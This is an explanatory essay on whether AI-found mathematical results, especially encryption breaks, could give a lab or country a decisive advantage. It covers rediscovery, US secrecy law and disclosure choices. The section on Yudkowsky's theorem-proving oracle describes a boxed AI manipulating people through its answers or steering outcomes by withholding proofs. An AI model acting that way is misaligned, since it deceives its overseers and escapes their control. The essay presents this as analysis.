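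In February 2026, more than 60 specialists discussed the same subject at a meeting in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they thought AI could automate parts of weapons research that already have plenty of data, such as simulation and the study of ageing weapons. They considered this less risky than using AI to advise leaders during a crisis.

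### What could a system with no experimental data add?

A mathematics-only AI could still help a weapons laboratory by finding a faster way to solve the laboratory's equations, proving how large a numerical error can be, or improving an approximation like Ufimtsev's. The laboratory would combine these results with its own measurements. A group without measurements could run the same algorithm but would have little reason to trust its output.

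A very fast simulation algorithm could replace some experiments by calculating their results from the laws of physics. Physicists have known the basic equations for electrons in ordinary matter since the 1920s, but predicting most material properties exactly takes too much computation. Atomic nuclei are harder, because practical models of the forces inside them contain constants that physicists obtain by fitting experimental data. Even with perfect predictions, a builder would still have to obtain the material, manufacture the parts accurately and check whether the finished object matched the design.

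### Why code-breaking needs less

Someone trying to break public-key encryption already has most of what a weapons designer must work to get. The key's owner publishes the public key, and the scheme's designers publish exactly how it works, so the attacker has no unknown properties to measure. The finished attack is a program, which anyone can copy without a factory. The attacker can also test it privately on a newly generated key, whereas a nuclear test produces seismic waves that other countries monitor.

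| Case | What mathematics supplied | What else was needed | Time to first use or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Estimates of the material required; predictions of how designs would behave | Measurements, fissile material, manufacturing, a full-scale test | About 3 years from the Berkeley calculations |
| Hydrogen bomb | Evidence against one design; calculations for another | A new physical idea, nuclear materials, a full-scale test | About 7 years from the first ENIAC work |
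| Stealth aircraft | Predictions of radar echoes from edges | Coatings, precise manufacturing, radar measurements, flight tests | 15 years to a prototype; 21 to service |
| Attack on SIKE | A complete method for recovering the secret key | A program and an ordinary computer | Demonstrated in the attack paper itself, 25 years after Kani's theorem |

Code-breakers have sometimes needed more than mathematics. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used a theorem about permutations (rearrangements of a set of letters) to work out the internal wiring of the German army's Enigma machine. He also had intercepted messages, as well as manuals and some daily settings that a German informant had sold to French intelligence. Today's attackers still have to intercept traffic, and they need people or software to find the useful messages. But an attacker who wants to forge a signature needs only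 the public key and a way to deliver the forgery.

This difference also affects what governments can control. They can guard fissile material and look for enrichment plants even if a design becomes public, and some also restrict nuclear information by law. A practical break of encryption could run on ordinary computers, which are everywhere, so governments would have no comparable material to guard.

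Hardy's claim holds up better for weapons than for codes. Relativity explains why splitting an atomic nucleus releases so much energy, but chemists discovered fission in 1938 through laboratory experiments, and the wartime calculations at Los Alamos were mostly the kind of applied work that he excluded from his claim. As Plus magazine observes, he was very wrong about number theory, which cryptographers now use. In 1940 he could not have foreseen RSA or known that Rejewski had already put pure mathematics to military use, because Poland had kept that work secret.

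## Would a secret result be decisive for whoever held it?

A secret mathematical result can be very useful to a country without deciding a conflict. Polish code-breakers read many of the German army's Enigma messages between 1933 and 1938, but Germany still conquered Poland in 1939.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Even very large advantages can fall short of this. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It gained a great deal of influence, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

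A temporary lead could still be decisive if the holder used it to prevent everyone else from catching up. Whether a secret result is decisive therefore depends on how long the holder is the only one who has it and what the holder can do in that time.

### Enigma

The Enigma machine swapped letters in pairs, so if A became B, then B became A. The pairs changed with every letter typed. For each message the operator chose a three-letter key and typed it twice at the start to guard against errors. The first and fourth letters of the transmission were therefore the same letter encrypted with two different sets of pairs.

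Suppose the alphabet has six letters. The first set of pairs is A–B, C–D and E–F, and the fourth is B–C, D–E and F–A. If a message starts with A, the hidden letter is B, so the fourth letter is C. In the same way, C leads to E, and E leads back to A, which closes a loop of three letters. B leads to F, F to D, and D back to B, which makes a second loop of three.

An eavesdropper with several dozen messages from one day could trace these loops without knowing any of the keys. Rejewski used a theorem that two such sets of pairs always produce an even number of loops of each length. He wrote equations for the machine's unknown wiring based on the same idea, and could solve them because the settings the French had bought removed enough of the unknowns.

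The loops also helped the Poles find each day's settings. Most of Enigma's possible settings came from a plugboard, which swapped letters using cables. Swapping letters changes which letters appear in a loop but not the loop's length. The lengths depended only on the three rotors, which had 6 × 26³ = 105,456 possible settings, few enough for the Poles to catalogue.

Germany undid most of this without knowing that anyone had broken the machine. A new component in November 1937 made the catalogue useless, and the Poles had to start again. In September 1938 the army changed how operators sent their keys. In December it added two rotors to choose from, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. Poland could no longer keep up, and in July 1939 it gave its methods to Britain and France.

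British code-breakers at Bletchley Park went on to read Enigma traffic on a much larger scale, but Britain had to limit how it used the results. Only a small circle of officers knew the source. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found the convoy. Germany investigated Enigma's security several times and decided that the machine was safe.

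Reading German messages did not guarantee victory. Decrypts gave the British commander on Crete detailed warning of the German airborne invasion in May 1941, but he still lost the island. In February 1942, German submarines in the Atlantic added a fourth rotor to their Enigma machines, and the Allies could not read their messages for about ten months. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran and official historian, estimated that code-breaking shortened the war by two to four years. His estimate is necessarily a guess, and the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945 anyway. Even if he was right, code-breaking helped a coalition with more factories and soldiers win sooner.

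### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography before anyone published it. James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a scheme that was essentially RSA. His version used n itself as the public exponent, so the public key in the earlier toy example would be just the number 3233. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson worked out what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

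Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their key exchange method in 1976, and RSA followed in 1977, so GCHQ's lead was less than three years for key exchange and less than four for RSA. The agency did not acknowledge its discoveries until 1997.

GCHQ gained little from its secret work on public-key cryptography. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and the agency already had couriers who could deliver keys. Public-key cryptography is also most useful when strangers adopt the same method, as browsers and online shops later did, so keeping such a result secret gives up most of its benefit.

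### Differential cryptanalysis

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and IBM kept a method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, secret for much longer. The IBM designers of DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, knew of it by 1974, and the NSA knew of it too.

Differential cryptanalysis compares encryptions of two messages that differ in a chosen way. Many ciphers combine a message with the key by flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. If the messages are 101 and 110, they differ in the last two bits. With the key 011, they become 110 and 101, which still differ in the last two bits. The attacker can therefore track the difference through this step without knowing the key. Later steps scramble the difference, but if some of the resulting differences are more common than others, enough pairs of messages will reveal information about the key.

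Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Their attack on full DES needed about 2^47 chosen messages, which made it impractical. They also found that small changes to DES's tables usually made the cipher much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that IBM had chosen the tables to resist the method. He said IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the method would work against many other ciphers.

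The secret lasted about 16 years. Its known use was defensive, making an American standard safer for everyone who used it, including foreigners. The NSA may also have used it to read other countries' traffic, but it has not said so. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, was very vulnerable to it. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with at most about 2,000 chosen messages.

These leads lasted for years partly because very few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s. A laboratory with a secret result today would have many more competitors.

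### How long would the holder be alone?

Independent rediscovery means that someone else finds the same result without learning it from the first finder. Suppose a laboratory finds a break, and three rivals, working independently, would each take twelve months on average to find it. Suppose also that each rival's rate of discovery is constant, so a rival who has not yet succeeded is equally likely to do so in any month.

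The chance that a particular rival still lacks the result after t months is e^(−t/12). The chance that all three lack it is this number cubed, or e^(−t/4). The expected exclusive period is therefore four months, and there is a 50% chance that someone catches up within 2.8 months.

| Rivals | Expected exclusive period | Chance of being alone after 6 months | Chance of being alone after 12 months |
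|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 61% | 37% |
| 3 | 4 months | 22% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 0.7% | Less than 0.01% |

Real discoveries don't arrive at constant rates. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan failed to solve a problem in quantum cryptography, then returned to it a couple of years later with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. He submitted a proof about two weeks after he had the idea. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, who used the same model, had submitted theirs three hours and 18 minutes earlier.

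They were not fully independent either, because Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. Ananth was not surprised by the overlap, since "everybody has access" to the model.

Shared causes can lengthen or shorten the four-month estimate. If all three rivals would succeed at the same moment, perhaps because they are waiting for the same new chip, the holder would be alone for twelve months on average. But if whatever helped the holder also helped the rivals, they are probably close behind when the holder succeeds, and each will need far less than the estimated twelve months.

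### Two proofs on 16 October

The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggest that rivals can be very close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each say that an internal model found its algorithm on 16 October 2026. OpenAI announced its result ten days later. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate paper within hours and that Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input. Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, called it a complete shock that everything happened on the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

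Both dates come from the companies themselves and are unconfirmed. Anthropic published quickly, which suggests that it had most of the work ready before OpenAI's announcement. But three outside scientists had spent the ten days helping make OpenAI's proof readable, so other people knew about it before it became public.

If a rival has the same chance of finding a result each day and would take twelve months on average, that chance is about 1 in 365. When two laboratories find the same result on the same day, a common cause, such as similar models working on the same famous problem, is therefore a more natural explanation than luck. But people notice these coincidences and ignore results that only one laboratory finds. If two laboratories had 100 results in common, each with a 1 in 365 chance of matching dates, the chance of at least one match would be 24%.

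A single pair of dates can't show how long a lead would last on average. In a second case, Anthropic's paper on attacking seven-round AES and an academic paper with a similar idea appeared a day apart. But researchers already knew that both problems were important. An attack that depends on an obscure theorem like Kani's might take rivals much longer to find.

Rumours can also shorten a lead. In the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the company's model developed its full proof over a weekend. According to Scientific American, this was after Buckmaster says OpenAI heard of his and Alpöge's progress. Bubeck denied that the news had any influence. Whoever is right, a rival with a strong model may need only a few days once it knows a problem can be solved.

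If both laboratories had kept their October results secret, each might have believed it was the only one with such a result. A holder can't tell how long it remains the only one, so it could make plans based on a lead that has already ended.

### Detection and replacement

The holder of a secret result can also lose its advantage by using it. German code-breakers read a British convoy cipher for much of the war, until the British learned of this from decrypted Enigma messages and replaced the cipher in June 1943.

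Reading intercepted traffic leaves no trace on the victim's computers, although acting on what it reveals may expose the secret. Forged signatures and stolen cryptocurrency are much easier to notice. If heavy use would expose the secret in four months on average, and rediscovery by someone else would also take four months on average, the expected period of exclusive use would be only two months, because the rates of independent risks add.

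Rediscovery doesn't protect the victims. If the second finder also keeps the result secret, two organizations can read the traffic instead of one. The victims are safe only after they replace the scheme, which can take years. They may replace it for unrelated reasons, as Germany did with Enigma.

Forgery may be the best way to turn a short lead into a longer one. Someone who can forge the signature on a software update could install a backdoor in a network, which might remain after the owner replaces the broken signature scheme. The forger would still have to get the update onto the network and avoid detection. Computers that check updates in some other way, or never connect to outside networks, would be harder to reach. A successful attack could do enormous damage, but it would not give the attacker an army or control of territory.

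Precautions can reveal part of a secret too. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The three bodies did not identify the discoveries and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

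Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that an executive at a security company thought the NSA was responding to a rumour that AI had cracked 2048-bit RSA. The rumour is unconfirmed, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The NSA's guidance suggests 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch to post-quantum cryptography. This would be strange advice if the agency knew of a practical polynomial-time factoring method, because the longer keys would hardly slow it down. The advice does not rule out a smaller improvement in factoring.

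### Harvest now, decrypt later

The earlier Diffie–Hellman example shows how a break can expose messages recorded years earlier. The eavesdropper saw the numbers 29, 2, 3 and 7 but could not find the shared secret, 16. Someone who saved those four numbers and the encrypted messages that followed could calculate 16 and decrypt the messages once a fast method for discrete logarithms appeared. Replacing the scheme in the meantime would protect new messages but not the saved ones.

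Websites now usually create fresh secret exponents for every connection. This stops someone who later steals a website's long-term key from reading old traffic. Someone with a mathematical break could still compute the exponents from the public numbers in each recording, but would have to do so separately for each connection. If finding each exponent took a machine one day, that machine could open only 365 recorded connections a year. Many older websites instead had browsers encrypt each connection's key with the same RSA key, so factoring one number would open every recording made with it.

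The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin report. One precedent is Venona, a project in which American code-breakers spent decades on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. Every page of key used to encrypt them should have been unique, but around 1942 the Soviet Union printed thousands of pages in duplicate and bound them into different pads, which let the Americans read some of the messages. Venona helped identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy in 1949, but he had long since passed on information about the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb that year.

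Old messages lose value at different rates. A plan for next week's troop movements is soon worthless, while the name of a secret agent or the design of a weapon may matter for decades. A secret method of breaking encryption is most useful to organizations that have been recording encrypted traffic. An intelligence agency with a large archive could gain years of its rivals' secrets at once, even if it were the only one with the method for just a few months. An AI laboratory that found the same method would probably have no such archive.

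### Is there a theorem that would change the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that it is hard to name a theorem whose proof would change the world's course. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the argument as a conversation. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it could manipulate people through its answers, so she limits its output to a few bits. When she suggests asking it which of two policies is better, he replies that a hostile AI could steer the future even through that choice.

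Alice finally proposes a one-bit oracle of the kind described earlier. It would prove theorems that people chose in advance, using the standard axioms of mathematics (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory). Thermite would destroy the proof checker after it answered.

Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says researchers at MIRI rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is coming up with the theorems. If they had had the box from the beginning, their field might be a week or a month further along. Letting the system suggest theorems would make it more useful but again give it many ways to influence people.

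Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved that no such theorem exists. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him as saying that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else".

His argument works less well for code-breaking. Bob assumes that people don't know which theorem to ask for, but an attacker who has a public key knows exactly what to ask. Five yes-or-no questions about divisors were enough to factor the toy RSA key. For AES-128, an attacker with a couple of known message blocks and their encryptions could find a matching key in 128 questions, by asking whether such a key starts with 1, then asking about the next bit, and so on. A comment on the Arbital page makes the same point about puzzles in general.

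The holder could extract an algorithm in the same way. The first question might be whether some 10,000-bit program starts with 1 and has a reasonably short proof that it factors every 2048-bit number within 2^40 steps. If such a program exists, the holder could recover it bit by bit with 10,000 questions and then run it without the box. But many programs might qualify, and the system could influence which one the holder gets by withholding some proofs. Asking for an algorithm therefore makes the box more useful but weakens the safety that Alice wanted.

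The argument is also about saving the world, which is often harder than doing harm. Saving the world from dangerous AI would require stopping every such system, wherever it was built, while a thief needs only one valuable key. So a theorem-proving system could still do harm even if it is hard to find a theorem that would save the world. That difficulty is better evidence against a decisive advantage, because it is also hard to name a single theorem that would let its holder dominate the world.

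The box itself may be the best candidate for a decisive secret. According to another comment on the Arbital page, it is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. Anyone with a powerful enough version would already have a practical method for solving NP-complete problems, and could keep using it on new keys, circuits and proofs.

The same applies to less powerful systems. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Paturi, the other proposer of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that publishing a proof does not give people equal access to the tools that produced it. A laboratory that loses its lead on one theorem still has the system that might find the next. A lasting advantage is more likely to come from a much better system than from any single result, but the October dates suggest that at least two laboratories have systems of similar ability.

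## Who decides whether a dangerous result is published?

When a private company's model finds a way to break encryption, US law mostly lets the company decide whether to publish it. Since the 1970s, the US government has tried to control cryptographic research through patent law, export law and voluntary review, with limited success. The government has much more power over information about nuclear weapons.

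### Secrecy orders and the Davida case

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when somebody seeks a US patent. If a defence agency believes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it any number of times. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

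In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed with public research money. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

The law was no more effective in 1987, when the US Army obtained a secrecy order against three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who had applied for a patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. They had already presented the work at conferences, and the government soon withdrew the order.

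Nobody can patent a theorem as such, but an inventor can sometimes patent an algorithm as part of a working method, as happened with RSA. Even then, the Act has little effect on a company that never applies for a patent.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms-export law. Martin Hellman went ahead that October and, on legal advice, presented two students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the risk.

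The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

During the 1980s some authors submitted papers to the NSA for review before publication, but this could keep a result secret only if the author controlled every copy. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Outside readers already had the paper, and one of them gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

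### Information that is secret from birth

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. No official has to mark it as secret. The law makes no exception for private citizens who work it out from public sources.

The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly limiting free speech for a time.

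In September, before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

No equivalent rule covers cryptography. A weapons calculation by an AI system would probably be secret as soon as the system wrote it down, but an attack on a cipher would not.

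### Source code as speech

In the early 1990s, US export law treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm with its source code, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The case therefore left no binding appeals ruling, although a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

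Both earlier cases concerned software that protects messages, whereas *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned software that defeats encryption. The judges accepted that the program was speech but upheld a ban on posting it because it removed the copy protection from DVDs. A court might likewise allow a ban on a working program that breaks the encryption banks use, but a ban on the underlying theorem would be harder to defend.

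### Vulnerabilities the government already knows about

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that the public does not know about. Under a charter published in 2017, officials from about ten departments and agencies weigh a flaw's value for intelligence against the risk to people who rely on the affected product. The charter favours disclosure in most cases. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and agencies that find a flaw in a cryptographic function approved by the NSA must report it to the NSA first. An agreement with whoever supplied the information can also restrict disclosure.

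A case from 2017 shows the danger of keeping a software flaw secret. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

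### Which rules could reach a company's theorem?

| Rule | When it applies | Could it cover an attack on a cipher found by a company's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone seeks a patent | Only if the company applies for one |
| Atomic Energy Act | Information concerns nuclear weapons or fissile material | No, though it could cover a weapons calculation |
| Classification | The government owns, commissions or controls the information | Mainly if the company did the work for the government |
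| Export controls | Someone shares unpublished technology with a foreign person | Possibly, before publication |
| Copyright law on copy protection | Someone distributes a tool for defeating it | Possibly a working program |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A US agency knows of the flaw | It guides the agency, not the company |

Export law can make it simpler to publish an attack openly than to warn foreign experts privately. A company may need a licence to email an unpublished attack to a single cryptographer abroad, but publishing it for anyone to read generally takes it outside the controls.

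Other countries have stricter rules. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the government within two days, and restricted what researchers may publish or send abroad before a fix is ready. It is unclear how those rules would apply to a purely mathematical result, and no American court has ruled on a theorem found by an AI system.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

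Anthropic chose who would see its 2026 attacks and when. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the company told HAWK's designers in June and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its findings. It arranged for the HAWK attack to be posted to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July, when it announced the results. The delay put no users at risk because nobody was using HAWK, and it gave the designers at least four weeks to check the attack.

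The company left open what researchers should do if a model broke a system in everyday use. It suggested that universities, governments and industry would need to answer that together.

Anthropic shared the lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them on 30 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The US government also received drafts.

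The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason to keep the findings secret for so long when they had no immediate effect on online security. No company had to prepare a fix, but the reviewers needed time to estimate the resources the attack would require, and without that estimate the papers might have caused even more alarm.

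### The factoring rumours

A rumour spread that an AI laboratory had found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers, but it remains unconfirmed. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) dates the rumour to mid-November.

On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once worked at OpenAI, commented on his blog that he had heard many such rumours about OpenAI, Anthropic or both. He later crossed out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

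The next day he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had results that would break some of the cryptography now in use. He cited several reliable sources but had not seen the results. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he was much less sure what the results were, and that he warned the story might have changed as people passed it on. He added that the results he considered nearly certain were far from a fast factoring method. EconoTimes says he rejected the factoring rumour, but Infobae's fuller account suggests only that he stopped supporting it.

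On 27 November he claimed more specifically that the laboratories would soon publish a major theoretical advance in code-breaking that did not endanger deployed systems. Anthropic's lattice papers fit that description. He said he had no concrete information about the more dangerous results people were discussing, but felt obliged to take them seriously.

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, had heard rumours of breakthroughs in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a structured-lattice problem, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'*. The Ring-LWE rumour was closest to what Anthropic published, so the rumours may have been partly right, but outsiders could not tell which part. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reports that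 Guillemet doubted anyone had a complete break.

Google added to the confusion by publishing research on factoring on 25 November. Its algorithms are subexponential and do not break RSA.

Some mathematicians took the companies' silence as evidence that they were withholding results. Digi24 reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noticed that the large volume of AI-generated mathematics included nothing on encryption, and thought it likely that the companies were hiding such work or selling it to the government. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic had published attacks on two ciphers in July and released the lattice papers soon afterwards.

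By 3 December, no laboratory had publicly claimed a fast factoring method and nobody had demonstrated one. On 2 December, the US government said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. That statement gives some support to Aaronson's broader claim, but none to the factoring rumour.

### How a review group became part of the scare

On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's 21 members came from universities, research institutions and industry and served in a personal capacity. The group offered advice on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and prepare for future failures. Its website did not explain how it would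 choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, and listed its first statement only as "Forthcoming".

Weis then clarified that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he was not announcing anything. But by then, as Knodel points out, people had taken the existence of a group for handling broken encryption as evidence that someone had broken it.

Hours later, an organiser of an MIT workshop renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which prompted more speculation, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard from a few people that 2048-bit RSA had been broken, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claims. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid the rumours. Hours before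 the papers came out, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies, according to MeriTalk.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". The Block reports that he also objected to having to reassure cryptocurrency owners himself. Knodel instead blamed breathless commentary and argued that people should have waited for the disclosure.

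Kobeissi is more convincing. Anthropic could have stated that its result did not affect any deployed system, which would have revealed almost nothing to an attacker. The statement might not have ended the scare, though, because the RSA rumours concerned a different alleged discovery. Aaronson had already offered much the same reassurance on 27 November without stopping the rumours.

Routine reassurance would also create a problem, because if a company always announced that harmless results were harmless, its silence about another result would suggest that it had found something dangerous. Intelligence agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny anything, but a company that did the same would be unable to correct false alarms.

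### Proving possession without revealing the method

A laboratory can show that it has a fast factoring method, without explaining the method, by factoring a number that existing methods can't factor. Factoring RSA-2048, the 2048-bit number on the same public list as RSA-896, would be convincing, because nobody is known to have done it.

RSA-896 is too small for this purpose because a team with enough hardware could factor it with the number field sieve. The Straits Times reports that the September work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

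A zero-knowledge proof convinces a sceptic that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a laboratory claims that it can factor the toy key 3233. The sceptic squares a secret number, 1808, divides the result by 3233 and sends the laboratory the remainder, 301. Finding a number whose square leaves this remainder is essentially as hard as factoring 3233. The laboratory finds 100, whose square, 10,000, also leaves 301.

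The laboratory should not send 100 to the sceptic, who could then factor the key too, because 1808 − 100 = 1708 shares the factor 61 with 3233. Instead, the two play a game.

1. The laboratory picks a random number, say 50, and sends the remainder of its square, 2500.
2. The sceptic tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the laboratory reveals 50, and the sceptic checks that 50² = 2500.
4. On tails, it reveals the remainder of 50 × 100, which is 1767. The sceptic checks that 1767² leaves the same remainder as 2500 × 301, which is 2444.

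Someone who doesn't know a root can prepare for heads or for tails, but not both, and so fails half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is about one in a million. Each answer alone looks like a random number, so the sceptic learns nothing about the secret root, 100. The laboratory must use a new random number in every round, because anyone who saw both answers for the same number, 50 and 1767, could calculate the secret.

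In March 2026, Google researchers announced a more efficient quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves but withheld the circuit, the list of operations that a quantum computer would perform. They could not demonstrate the attack by breaking a key because no existing quantum computer could run it. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit of the stated size that gave correct answers on test inputs.

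The security firm Trail of Bits then found errors in Google's checking program. It used them to make the program accept a proof that the firm had a better circuit, when it had no such circuit. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claim still held. But a zero-knowledge proof is reliable only if the program that defines the claim is correct.

Proving that one has an attack also reveals to rivals that it exists. In October 2017, Czech researchers announced that they could break many RSA keys generated by Infineon chips. They had warned the company roughly eight months earlier, and they withheld the full method for about two weeks after the announcement. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange used the limited public details to reconstruct an attack before the full method was published.

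### Four ways to handle a dangerous result

| Option | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Researchers; defenders who can switch quickly; attackers without their own method | Users who cannot switch; any agency that was secretly using the attack |
| Coordinated disclosure | Companies and governments that receive the warning | Organizations left off the list, if the secret leaks or someone rediscovers the attack |
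| Disclosure to one government | That government's defenders and intelligence agencies | Other countries; users whom the government decides not to warn |
| Permanent secrecy | The holder, if it uses the attack; anyone who finds the same attack independently | Everyone who goes on trusting the broken scheme |

Full publication works best for cryptographic schemes that nobody uses yet. Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that AI code-breaking had arrived at an ideal time, because researchers are still considering many new standards. Each published attack helps them choose. Publishing an attack on a scheme in everyday use is riskier, because criminals could run it while users were still replacing their software.

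Coordinated disclosure means telling affected parties about a weakness privately before publishing it. Companies often get 90 days to fix an ordinary software flaw. In the earlier example, with three rivals who would each take twelve months on average to find the same result, the chance that none of them finds it within 90 days is about 47%. A private warning can give defenders a head start, but replacing a public-key scheme can take ten years or more, and at least one rival would almost certainly find the attack before everyone had switched.

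If a company tells only one government that an encryption scheme can be broken, that government can protect its own networks, read other people's messages, or do some of both by quietly replacing the scheme in its own systems first. Telling several governments could reduce the temptation to exploit the weakness, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Keeping an attack secret permanently avoids immediate panic but leaves the scheme's users exposed to the next person who finds it. The holder must also guard the method for as long as anyone uses the scheme, and the NSA failed to keep its Windows tool secret.

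A laboratory could also decide not to search for dangerous results. The Standard relays a report by The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Stopping would spare OpenAI the difficult decision of whether to publish an attack, but a rival could still find the same one.

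Staged disclosure is probably the least harmful way to handle a practical break of a widely used cryptographic scheme. The company would first warn software makers and several governments. Within weeks, it would announce that the scheme is unsafe and prove that it has an attack, but it would publish the method later. Users would know they had to switch schemes, and most criminals would have to wait for the method or work it out themselves.

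### Early access and failed attacks

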